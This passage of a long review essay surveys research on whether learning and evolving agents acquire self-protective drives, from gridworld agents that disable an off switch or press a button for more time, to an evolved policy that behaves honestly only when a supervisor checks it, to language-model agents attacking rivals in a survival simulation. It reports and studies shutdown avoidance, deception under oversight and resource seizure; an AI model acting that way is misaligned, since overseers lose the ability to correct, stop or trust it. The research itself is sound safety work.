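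The two methods give different results when somebody interrupts the agent. Suppose a robot in a doorway can enter a corridor with a parcel worth 10 at the far end, or take a detour to a parcel worth 8. Half the time, a supervisor overrides the robot in the corridor and makes it reverse out, which ends the run with nothing. With no discounting (g = 1), both methods learn that going forward from the corridor is worth 10 and reversing is worth 0. Q-learning values entering the corridor at the larger of these, 10, so the robot goes in. Sarsa averages over the actions that actually follow, which gives 5, so the robot learns to take the detour. If α is 0.1, a single interruption lowers Sarsa's estimate of entering the corridor from 10 to 9 and leaves Q-learning's at 10.

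The Q-learning robot earns an average of 5 per run when it could have earned 8. It never learns this because its table records each override as the robot's own choice to reverse, so the entry for going forward stays at 10. If the engineers recorded the action the robot chose instead of the one it carried out, that entry would fall to 5 and the robot would take the detour too.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely interruptible agents*, saw that this blind spot could be useful. They worried that if people sometimes stop an agent with a big red button, it might learn to disable the button. They call an agent safely interruptible if it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them, and they prove that Q-learning already meets this definition and that Sarsa does after a simple change. The agent must keep exploring, and the supervisor can't interrupt it all the time while it learns,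 although the chance of interruption can rise towards certainty, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains.

### An off switch in a warehouse

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea on agents that used small neural networks instead of tables. The agent has to walk through a warehouse corridor to a goal worth 50 points, and it loses a point at every step. One square in the corridor has a 50 per cent chance of freezing the agent until the run ends at step 100. Stepping on a button elsewhere disables this interruption, but reaching it takes a longer route.

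Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, reuses the test, with a direct route of 8 steps and a route via the button of 12. An uninterrupted agent therefore scores 42 on the direct route and 38 via the button. But an agent frozen by an interruption keeps losing points and finishes with −100, so the direct route averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29, far below the 38 earned via the button.

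Leike and colleagues tested two then-recent algorithms: Rainbow, an elaborate version of Q-learning, and A2C, which adjusts its policy directly towards actions that brought more reward than expected. They trained each for a million steps with 20 different random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions. The safety score counted only uninterrupted runs, so the two algorithms differed by just 4 points on the researchers' graphs. Rainbow's result also depended on a small change to its program, which made it record the action carried out instead of the one it had chosen.

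Leike and colleagues linked the result to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following ("on-policy", like Sarsa and A2C) or the best policy it could follow ("off-policy", like Q-learning). Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction doesn't determine the result. They tested a "virtual" Sarsa, whose learning rule uses the next action that the agent's policy picks, even when a supervisor overrides that action. This agent left the switch alone even though it is on-policy.

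Langlois and Everitt also used a second test from the original set, in which a flask of whisky worth 5 points is on the way to gold worth 50. An agent that drinks the whisky then moves mostly at random. They used a smaller grid and made the moves after drinking tend to lead away from the gold.

| Method | What it learns from | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | No | Yes |
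| Virtual Sarsa | The next action its policy picks | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | The next action carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward of whole policies | Yes | No |

The methods that tolerated the off switch also drank the whisky, while those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. In both tests, something takes control away from the agent's policy, and each method either takes this into account or doesn't. Making an agent indifferent to interruption may therefore also make it careless about damage to itself. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can sometimes get both behaviors right by recording the damage as part of the environment and the interruption as an override.

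Their most striking result comes from a task with only three states. The agent chooses between doing a job for real and doing it in a simulation, and 10 per cent of the time it ends up in the other one. Doing the job properly gives a reward of 2 for real and 0 in simulation, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either case. Before the real job, a supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the job and the agent gets −3.

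In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies found a policy that behaves honestly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in the real environment. Its average reward is 2.7, compared with 1.8 for behaving honestly in both. The Q-learning agent exploited the flaw in both, was caught by the supervisor, and averaged −2.6. An agent can evidently learn to look cooperative, and so avoid being stopped, without understanding the supervisor.

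### Buying more time

More evidence comes from research on removing such habits. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) aimed for agents with no preference about how long they run before shutdown. For comparison, they also trained "default" agents with an ordinary reward.

In the main example, an agent collects coins worth 1, 2 or 3 in a small grid, and the run ends after four steps. Pressing a button adds four more steps. The button gives no reward, but the agent needs the extra time to reach the best coin. The agents' policies were lookup tables, trained with REINFORCE, a method that makes actions more likely if reward followed them. Each agent observed only its position, which coins were left and whether the button was still there, so it couldn't see how many steps remained. After 131,072 runs, the default agents pressed the button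 with probability close to 1 and then collected the best coin.

The researchers then changed the reward so that coins count for less if the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. In the i-th run of a series, they multiply the reward by

0.9^(a − (i − 1)/k),

where a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length and k is the number of lengths available. If the agent has pressed the button in all of the first three runs, coins in the fourth count for 0.85 of their normal value if it presses again and 1.17 if it doesn't. They also divide each coin's value by the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length, so that longer runs have no built-in advantage. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can. These agents pressed the button about half the time.

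*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that agents often resist shutdown because they would gain something by running longer, and that a neutral agent lacks this motive. The result also shows that the default agents' habit came from their reward, since both groups had the same grid, button and learning method, and changing the reward was enough to remove the habit.

### Boxes and ramps

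The extra time in these grids is a resource, since it is worth having only for what the agent can do with it. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that learned to gather and withhold physical tools. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained teams of simulated hiders and seekers in a space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders gained points while they were out of sight and lost points when a seeker saw them, and the scoring was reversed for seekers. Neither team earned points for touching the objects.

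The hiders took about 25 million episodes to learn to push boxes together into shelters. After about 75 million more, the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps away and lock them in place before hiding. This helped the hiders only because it stopped the seekers from using the ramps. Baker and colleagues count six phases of strategy, each of which pressured the other team to adapt.

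These agents were larger than the gridworld agents and their training was enormous, so they are a weaker example of simple agents. The hiders progressed slowly and seem to have learned to use each tool separately, once it began to help them win, whereas rats carry home pellets they may never eat. That looks more like a series of learned drives for particular objects than a general drive for resources. The behavior also depended on rivals, since hiders would have had no reason to build a shelter without seekers.

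### What training has to include

An agent that learns only from experience must meet a threat during training before it can learn to avoid it. If no supervisor ever stops the Sarsa robot, its table will show the corridor as the better route, just as the Q-learning robot's does. The learning rule must also take the threat into account. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) describes a grid with a cliff, where an agent that falls loses 100 points, returns to the start and learns from the fall. The researchers also send the agent back at random moments, but they skip the update for these resets, and the best policy stays the same. Likewise, if an engineer switches off a robot and discards the unfinished run, the robot learns nothing from the shutdown.

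The learner also has to survive its mistakes or be able to start again after them. In another of the 2017 gridworlds, a robot that isn't waterproof has to cross an island. Rainbow and A2C both learned to do it, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. A real robot would have been ruined the first time. Simulated agents restart after every death and keep what they learned, so unlike animals they can learn caution from accidents that are always fatal. Too much danger can also prevent learning. If the supervisor stopped the robot every time it entered the corridor, the robot would never discover the parcel and so would have no reason to avoid being stopped.

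Finally, the agent has to be able to do something about the threat, and it has to discover how by accident. Without the button, the best policy in the warehouse is to walk into the corridor and risk interruption, because −29 is better than −100 for standing around. Random moves will soon bring an agent to a button on a tiny grid, but they are much less likely to disable a real off switch, which might take a long sequence of correct actions with no reward until the end.

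The gridworlds' designers built them to meet all these conditions. They included a button that was worth pressing and checked whether agents pressed it. The results are good evidence that simple agents can acquire self-protective habits without being directly rewarded for self-protection. But they are little help in estimating how often this happens in training for ordinary jobs, where there may be no threat, or nothing the agent can do about one.

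### Old habits in new places

The early agents coped badly with change. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow and A2C to cross a lava lake by a bridge, then moved the bridge by one square. In the new layout, Rainbow's average score was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. The agents had learned a specific route rather than how to avoid lava, so some ran straight at the lava and others bumped into the same wall for the entire run.

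More varied training helps. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 coin-collecting grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured neutrality, which is 1 bit when an agent picks each of two run lengths half the time and 0 when it always picks the same one. Default agents scored 0.000 in the new grids under both training methods. A typical default agent, shown in one unfamiliar grid, almost always heads for the button and then usually collects the better coin.

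An agent that never pressed the button would also score zero, which weakens the score as evidence. The default agents were also much worse at collecting coins in the new grids, where one group's share of the available value fell from 0.947 to 0.667. Still, the typical agent kept its habit in grids it had never seen, which the agents in the lava test could not do. The variety of training grids seems to be the reason. In a separate comparison, agents with the neutral reward collected 0.510 of the available value in new grids after training on 34 designs, and 0.739 when the researchers added rotated, reflected and shifted copies to make 976.

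But the button was the same in every grid, and each network had a separate set of inputs that showed where the button was and how much time it would add. Learning to find a familiar object in a new grid is much simpler than recognising that unplugging the power cable would also end the run early. It seems unlikely that such an agent would protect the cable, since nothing in its training linked the cable to collecting coins.

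*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect more carry-over. It applies Turner and Tadepalli's counting argument to an agent that reaches a new state where it can choose to shut down. If the agent could keep revisiting many other states, far more of the shuffled reward functions favour staying on than shutting down. The argument has the same weakness as the original. It also assumes that the agent does what is best for some reward function when it gets to the new state, which isn't true of an agent that bumps into a wall for a hundred steps.

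Unpredictable carry-over is also a problem for safety methods. Thornley and colleagues point out that safe interruptibility only ensures that training never rewards an agent for avoiding shutdown, so the agent could still generalise wrongly and resist shutdown once it is in use. They add that the method doesn't work with policy-gradient algorithms such as A2C and REINFORCE.

Whether these habits count as instrumental goals depends on how much the term requires of the agent itself. The habits exist because they helped with something else. In a Sarsa table, a button has a high value only because value has spread back from the reward it leads to. The habits also arose under quite different rewards, for reaching a goal, collecting coins and staying out of sight. This makes them closer to instrumental convergence than the drives of the insects or mice, which all served reproduction.

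However, the agent doesn't record what the habit is for. Suppose the supervisor in the corridor example leaves for good. The Sarsa robot still values the corridor at 5 and the detour at 8, and with α at 0.1 it needs nine uninterrupted trips through the corridor before it prefers that route. If it tries the corridor at random once in 20 runs, it will keep taking the detour on most runs for about 180 runs after the supervisor has gone. A learned drive like this can persist after it stops being useful, whereas a reasoned subgoal need not.

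## Simulated organisms that evolve

The agents that learned to disable off switches and lock away ramps all had a reward that somebody had chosen. Evolution works without one, and a programmer can set it up in software by giving simulated creatures a store of energy, some food and a way to reproduce. Experiments with such populations can test whether selection produces drives for food and survival in machines, and how much intelligence those drives require.

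### Hunger as an input

*Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* (Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev, 2001) describes an early simulation with 200 agents in a row of 900 cells, where patches of grass appeared at random. Each agent could see its own cell and the two beside it, and could rest, move, jump, eat or mate. Every action used energy, and an agent with none left died. Seven artificial neurons determined each agent's actions. The agent inherited their 63 connection strengths from its two parents, with small random changes.

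Two of the network's nine inputs described the agent's own condition. If R is the agent's energy, R₀ a comfortable level and R₁ the level best suited to breeding, they were

hunger = max((R₀ − R)/R₀, 0) and urge to mate = min(R/R₁, 1).

R₁ was half of R₀, the comfortable level. An agent at a tenth of the comfortable level therefore had a hunger of 0.9 and an urge to mate of 0.2, while an agent at half that level had a hunger of 0.5 and an urge to mate of 1. Both inputs started with connection strengths of zero, so they could affect behaviour only if mutation changed those strengths. In a second series of runs, the researchers kept the two inputs switched off.

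| Chance of grass appearing in a cell at each step | Population with the two inputs | Population without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | Died out | Died out |
| 1 in 200 | Survived | Died out |
| 1 in 20 | Survived, with more agents | Survived |

Agents without the inputs evolved one new rule, which was to rest when they could see nothing of interest. Agents with the inputs also evolved to stop mating when they were short of energy, which probably saved many lives because the parents had to give each child as much energy as five portions of grass.

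The drive for food did not evolve here, because the researchers had set the first agents' connections so that they ate any grass they saw and tried to mate with any neighbour. Selection then made these instincts depend on the state of the agent's body, much as the fruit fly's circuit makes it brave electric shocks only when it is hungry. Sixty-three numbers were enough to specify this dependence.

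### Sixty thousand foragers

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger simulation, in which populations of up to about 65,000 agents evolved on grids of land and water. A neural network with 10,000 to 25,000 parameters and no memory determined each agent's actions. The first agents had random networks and no instincts. Each agent needed water, energy and biomass, a substance it had to pass on to its young. Every action used energy and water, and an agent that ran out soon died. The rest eventually died of old age.

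The agents receive no reward. An agent that has gathered enough resources can produce a copy of itself, and the simulator adds random noise to the copy's network. In *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, John (2026) quotes the project's leader, Aaron Walsman, as saying that an agent changes only through mutation.

The total biomass never changes, so on maps with a beach the population can slowly die out. Agents in the sea stumble onto land, fail to find their way back and die there, leaving their biomass behind. The sea can then support fewer and fewer agents. In one run the last agent died after about 185,000 steps, with nearly all the biomass lying uneaten on the beach.

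An agent could eat that biomass by walking inland and returning to the water in time. Agents with a compass, which tells them which of four directions they are facing, often evolved to do this. The researchers call this mining and count it as started once the biomass on land has fallen at least 10 per cent from its peak. They ran each combination below four times, for up to two million steps.

| Size of map | Agents at the start | Runs with mining, compass / no compass | Runs ending in extinction, compass / no compass |
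|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 / 0 | 1 / 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

Map size mattered as well as the compass. In another 192 runs, populations on the 512 × 512 map died out at about 1/25 the rate of those on the 128 × 128 map and started mining at about six times the rate. A larger population produces more mutations and is less likely to die out by chance before a useful one appears.

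The agents probably had no general grasp of where water was. When the researchers tried other maps, agents with a compass learned to mine in all eight runs on an island or an isthmus, but in only five of eight beside a lake or a channel. The researchers suggest this is because an agent on an island or an isthmus can always get back to water by walking straight east or west. No rule that simple works on the other two maps.

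Bejjani and colleagues also simulated an open ocean in which all agents could attack and some could see the 7 × 7 patch of cells around them. A dead agent drops whatever it was carrying, which its killer can then eat. On the 512 × 512 map, populations that could see averaged 16,345 agents, compared with 7,323 for blind ones. Sighted agents attacked on 1.5 per cent of steps and killed 0.75 agents per attack, while blind agents attacked three times as often and killed 0.38 per attack.

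This is good evidence that agents that can't plan can evolve to seek resources, including by force. It is weaker evidence about self-preservation. Returning to the water keeps an agent alive, but the researchers did not measure whether agents flee attackers. Blind agents sometimes crowd together, but agents that can see almost never do. This could mean that agents that can see avoid each other or just that they spread out to find food. The simulator is also designed so that agents die if they stop drinking, and software on an ordinary computer has no such need.

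### A controller with twenty parameters

In *Artificial Id* (2026), Yakov Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, tested whether selection could produce useful behaviour in an even simpler system, a controller with only twenty parameters that steers a simulated body around a virtual Petri dish. The dish contains two sources, one of which is food, and each gives off a signal that the body can detect only at close range. A third signal, which carries further, marks an estimate of where the food is. The controller turns these signals and the body's own motion into a push that moves the body.

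The controller receives no reward and no information about how long it has left. It runs the body until an internal clock runs out, and the clock drains twenty times more slowly near food. A mutated copy of a controller picked at random from those still alive then takes over the same body, wherever it happens to be. If a controller spends a fraction f of its time near food, its clock drains at an average of (1 − f) + f/20 of the normal rate, so it lasts

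1 / (1 − 0.95f)

times as long as a controller that never gets there. At f = 0.84 it lasts about five times as long.

Suppose half the controllers are food-finders of this kind and half never find food. Out of every six clocks that run out, about five belong to the second half. Three of the six replacements come from each half, so the food-finders gain about two places, even though no step scores controllers or compares them with each other.

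Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages in parallel for 100 lifetimes and repeated each condition with three random seeds. In the first of his three worlds, a built-in command weakly pushed the body towards a good estimate of the food's position. The controllers did better than this command alone because they had evolved a nearly constant backward push. It kept the body so slow that its heading stopped updating, and the two forces together held it just inside the feeding zone. Shkolnikov had at first thought the controllers were steering with their sensors.

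A constant push that used no sensors gave the same improvement. A steering controller that Shkolnikov built by hand did better, so selection had produced a strategy that was easy to reach but not the best available.

In the second world, he let the estimate go out of date while the food moved, so that a constant push would no longer be enough.

| Controllers in the second world | Share of time near food |
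|---|---|
| At the start | 0.034 |
| Best constant push, with no sensors | 0.405 |
| Steering controller built by hand | 0.674 |
| Evolved, with three seeds | 0.684, 0.740 and 0.856 |

Two controls make the result more convincing. When a controller's lifetime did not depend on food, the population stayed below 0.405, so mutation alone did not produce the result. When Shkolnikov removed the signal giving the food's direction, performance fell sharply, which shows that the evolved controllers were using that signal.

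In the third world he swapped left and right in that signal after 50 lifetimes. Populations that could no longer evolve steered away from the food and spent less than 1 per cent of their time near it. Those that kept evolving recovered to above 0.405 with all three seeds. They could also inherit the size of their mutations, which seems to have helped. Of two versions with fixed mutation sizes, one stayed near zero in every run, and the other reached 0.442, 0.531 and 0.048.

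In another test, the food moved to the other source. The evolving populations then spent 80.2%, 54.0% and 71.5% of their time near it, compared with 43.3%, 17.3% and 19.8% for populations that had stopped evolving.

Shkolnikov concludes that a drive can arise without general reasoning and without anyone specifying the behaviour as a goal. The experiment supports the first claim well. As he acknowledges, the second needs qualifying because survival is also a criterion. His rule that clocks drain slowly near food works much like a reward for being there, except that it changes which controllers exist without training any of them. The built-in push towards the food also favoured this behaviour.

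He also says that the results do not show self-preservation by an individual controller. A controller can't detect its clock, and nothing in the dish puts it at risk of being switched off. The population and the body it steers are what persist.

The "id" in his title, a word borrowed from Freud, is a drive that he proposes to connect to a language model. The drive would determine what the system keeps pursuing, and the language model would work out how to pursue it. He has not tested this combination. If it worked, a system could have a drive about as simple as a bacterium's but far greater abilities for pursuing it, so its intelligence would be a poor guide to where its drives came from.

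### Programs that copy themselves

Shkolnikov's simulation copies his controllers for them, and an agent in the Harvard study only has to choose an action called "reproduce". In other simulations, the creatures do the copying themselves. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s, the creatures are short computer programs that compete for memory and processing time. Ray started with a single self-copying program, written by hand. Mutations later produced parasites, shorter programs that ran their neighbours' copying code instead of having their own. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) also mentions symbiosis among Ray's programs.

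Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with no ancestor at all. Their main experiment works like this:

1. The computer fills 131,072 tapes with 64 random bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, and most of the rest do nothing.
2. It picks two tapes at random, joins them end to end and runs the result as one program, which can overwrite any part of itself.
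3. It cuts the tapes apart, returns them to the pool and repeats the process.

Self-copying programs took over the pool within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. In each round, all the programs in the pool were paired up. Very few of the copiers could have been there from the start, since they took over within the first 128 rounds in only 3 of the 1,000 runs. The simplest kind of copier writes itself over the second tape in the pair, taking the space the other program occupied.

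A new self-copying program has no defences, so if it comes second in a pair, the other program may destroy it before it can run. When the researchers placed a working self-copying program in a random pool, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of runs.

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, revised part of this account. The earlier paper attributed most copiers to programs modifying one another. Using a new test that detects individual copiers, Knierim and colleagues found about one per 5 million programs produced this way, compared with one per 29 million purely random strings and one per 94,000 random strings with a better mix of bytes. Chance can therefore produce the first copier, and interaction between programs is necessary only for the copier to spread, which is when selection begins.

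Some programming languages make copiers much rarer. In one called SUBLEQ, the shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose by itself. In a variant that allows a 25-byte copier, none arose after billions of executions.

One of their experiments did produce a faint form of self-protection. All the code shared one long tape, and the computer began running it at random points. Starting in the middle of a copier usually causes an error. Successful copiers tended to start with a long stretch of code that did nothing, and the researchers think this padding made such errors less likely, though it also meant fewer copies. The copiers had this protection without any way of detecting a threat.

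People can also write self-copying programs and release them. A computer worm spreads over a network without help from the users of the machines it infects. The Slammer worm of January 2003 was 376 bytes long and did little except send itself to random addresses, yet it infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. It had no intelligence, and it did nothing to preserve itself on any one machine. It existed only in working memory, so a restart removed it.

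Computer worms can spread widely without intelligence, but their drives did not evolve. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses copy themselves without the variation that selection needs.

### Competition between AI systems

These experiments are relevant to real AI only if a similar process determines which AI systems spread. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks natural selection may come to dominate AI development. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some spread more than others. AI systems seem to meet all three, because companies build different systems, reuse what works and drop the rest.

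Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish systems. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, the second agent has more options and will sometimes make more money, so rivals will copy it. He also expects agents to last longer if they persuade their overseers that an off switch is a needless liability, or if they become essential to a power grid. Some developers may build well-behaved systems, but he thinks others will outcompete them. He adds that generations of AI could pass in minutes, so this could happen quickly.

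*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" to describe traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. A system could be selfish in this sense without having any concern for itself.

Hendrycks also gives the instrumental reason for self-preservation, but that argument does not depend on selection, because an agent could reason this way in the first generation.

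Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on an economics blog, complains that Hendrycks offers only verbal arguments, although economics and evolutionary biology are full of formal models that he could have used. Even a crude model helps to show what the disagreement is about. Suppose that an unscrupulous agent brings in 10 per cent more business than a scrupulous one, that firms copy agents in proportion to the business they bring in, and that in each generation there is a probability q that somebody catches the unscrupulous agent and withdraws it. It gains ground when

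1.1 × (1 − q) > 1,

which means when q is below about 9 per cent. If q is 2 per cent, the unscrupulous agents' share grows from 1 per cent to 30 per cent in fifty generations. If q is 20 per cent, they all but disappear. The firms compete equally hard in both cases, so competition alone doesn't determine which kind of agent wins.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich reply, in effect, that people will keep q high. Dog breeders have often killed dogs that bit people, or stopped them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. This process meets Lewontin's conditions as well as wolf evolution does. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. He shows that AI meets the broad definition of natural selection, but his conclusion about selfishness holds only for blind selection, where no intelligent agent chooses.

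They argue that the important question is who controls reproduction. People decided what to build and release; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. AI development also differs from ordinary evolution because ideas pass freely between rival companies and designs can change in large leaps.

Boudry and Friederich don't think market competition changes this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. They concede that AI has far more uses than an aircraft and that its developers understand it less well. But plant breeders worked for centuries without knowing about genes, and their selection still wasn't blind, though some of their potatoes turned out poisonous. Domesticated AI also isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed it to kill.

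The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers several of their objections.

| Objection from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry | Boudry's answer |
|---|---|
| Breeders choose animals for traits such as fur or milk, which don't affect human control. Developers choose AI for its cognitive ability, which may. | Chess programs have become far stronger than grandmasters without becoming harder to control. |
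| Anyone can copy and modify openly released models, so nobody is in charge of their breeding. | Thousands of independent farmers and dog owners bred crops and dogs, and their different tastes produced different breeds. |
| A company may select for docility, but users and criminals may then select for virality or for evading filters. | This could do harm, but the harm would come from human intentions, as it does with cigarettes. |

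The second answer is reasonable, but the others are less so. An AI that manages a company's servers might have a representation of the computer it runs on, which a chess program does not. If criminals keep whichever programs are hardest to remove, they will end up with programs that resist removal, regardless of who is to blame.

Boudry also claims that a desire for self-preservation must come from either a programmer or thousands of generations of blind selection. The agents that learned to disable an off switch in a simulated warehouse had neither. Their behaviour may be too simple to count as a desire, but it is the kind that people worry about.

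Hendrycks anticipated another difficulty with domestication, that an AI might hide its selfishness to pass selection. Boudry and Friederich call this circular, because such an AI would already have to be selfish. Langlois and Everitt's evolved policy suggests otherwise, since it behaved honestly only while a supervisor was checking but had no earlier motive to conceal anything. It was a case of domestication because people had chosen the selection criterion. Breeders get whatever passes their tests, which may not be what they wanted. The constant backward push in Shkolnikov's first world is a harmless example.

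Müller and his colleagues think some research is moving closer to blind selection. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves and the best versions produce more offspring. Boudry answers that "best" means scoring well on programming tests that people picked. He is right about the present system, which is far more like a breeding programme than like Tierra.

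### What training selects for

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people import their expectations about AI from biology. In *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), he argues that evolution selects whole organisms. An organism that fails to maintain itself leaves no descendants, so self-preservation comes before everything else. Machine learning instead selects the parameters that make the fewest errors on training tasks, along with the designs, training methods and data that lead to useful systems. None of this selection targets the system's own continuation.

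Drexler also argues that an organism that dies early contributes nothing to later generations, while a network that performs badly halfway through training is still a step towards a better one. People can shut a model down and restart it, which is impossible with an animal. A fleet of robots can pool what its members learn without any particular robot having to survive. He therefore expects AI to respond to requests without having survival drives. He worries most that developers will select systems for pleasing people, as social media companies have selected algorithms for engagement, with harmful results.

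Drexler allows for exceptions. Language models learn from text by people who want to live and gain power, and can imitate them. Reinforcement learning, design choices and the pursuit of profit can also produce self-preserving behaviour. He calls such behaviour contingent because it depends on conditions that developers can change, whereas survival is the basis of everything an animal does.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger exception than Drexler's account suggests. Thornley and colleagues' coin collectors learned to press a button for extra time, although nobody rewarded them for staying on. Drexler notes that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to try to play often. This fits the coin collectors, which had no reason to seek another run. His argument is therefore stronger against a general drive to survive than against a habit of staying on until the job is done. The difference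 may not matter much for a system whose job lasts for years.

He also argues that the burden of proof is unequal, because those who fear AI must show that every sufficiently capable system will become a dangerous agent, while he only has to show that some designs avoid this. Hendrycks's argument directly challenges this, since the existence of safe designs is little reassurance if less safe ones make more money.

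Drexler's safe designs therefore have to be competitive too, and he gives some reason to think they could be. He proposes that separate AI systems should draw up plans, assess them, carry out limited tasks and monitor the results, while people make the decisions. Large organisations already divide their work this way. But a company that also let its AI make the decisions might move faster, and Drexler doesn't show that it would do worse in the market.

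### If programs went feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, selection would favour those that resisted being switched off. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral in this sense, by accident or through malice. Müller and his colleagues believe that evolving AI could be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence, according to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of Boudry's essay.

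They also warn that trying to remove such programs could make matters worse, because any measure that kills most but not all of them leaves the resistant ones to multiply, as antibiotics do with bacteria. Boudry accepts this but expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. The Harvard simulations suggest that small populations would be especially vulnerable at first.

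An escaped AI would also start out domesticated. A reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that humans bred. But docility might not last if it led the AI to make fewer copies of itself. In Shkolnikov's third world, evolving populations took no more than 50 lifetimes to replace a response that had become harmful.

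Those populations had a steady supply of mutations, while computers normally copy files exactly. An escaped program would evolve only if something kept changing its code. Some viruses are already written to alter their own code. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine use a more powerful method, in which a language model writes each new version.

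## Language-model agents

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and behave well. To make it an agent, they describe a situation to it and let it choose an action. They then carry out the action, describe the result, and let it choose again.

Language-model agents fit the argument from animals awkwardly. Many can answer graduate-level science questions, so they are not simple in the way a wasp is, although a wasp is much better at finding its way around a garden. They have no body to maintain, and each run ends when the conversation does, so it isn't obvious whether a model's survival would mean the survival of its parameter file, the run or the job. They also learned from text by people who want to live, so any drive to preserve themselves may come from that text, which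 can't be true of a mouse that runs from a dark disc.

Language-model agents are useful evidence because developers train several sizes of the same model in similar ways, which lets researchers compare weak models with strong ones. If the weak models protect themselves as often as the strong ones, high intelligence can't be the cause of the behaviour.

### Hungry models on a grid

Sugarscape is a well-known simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, replaced those agents with language models. Their world has 30 × 30 cells, of which an agent can see only the nearest, and it works like this:

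- Moving costs 2 units of energy, and staying still or sending a message costs 1.
- Stepping onto food gives 50 units.
- Producing an offspring costs 150.
- An agent can give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.
- An agent that runs out of energy dies.

The researchers used eight models. Four came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a "mini" version of each), two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4 and the smaller, older Claude 3.5 Haiku) and two from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Flash).

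The researchers gave the agents no goal, but their prompt was hardly neutral. They told the agents that they would "die" without energy and could "attack and kill" others. Each turn, they also listed the agent's parent, its descendants and the number of steps it had survived, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". Using softer words for attacking made little difference in preliminary trials.

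Agents on their own foraged well. GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps. All the models gathered two to three times as much energy when given food positions as coordinates instead of a map made of text characters. To save money, the researchers tested unlimited reproduction only with GPT-4o-mini. Its population grew exponentially. Most agents reproduced soon after they had enough energy to do so, while some saved up more first.

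Behaviour varied more when agents could also share and attack, with the population capped at 60. Over 1,000 steps, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. GPT-4.1-mini agents kept trying to reproduce, shared little and never attacked. Once they had plenty of energy, they settled near the food, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

Two further experiments put the agents' survival at risk. In the first, two agents with 20 units each started side by side in a world with no food. In the second, the researchers told an agent to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. The route was sometimes safe and sometimes led through poison that the agent had been warned would soon kill it.

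| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Went for treasure, safe route | Went for treasure, deadly route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
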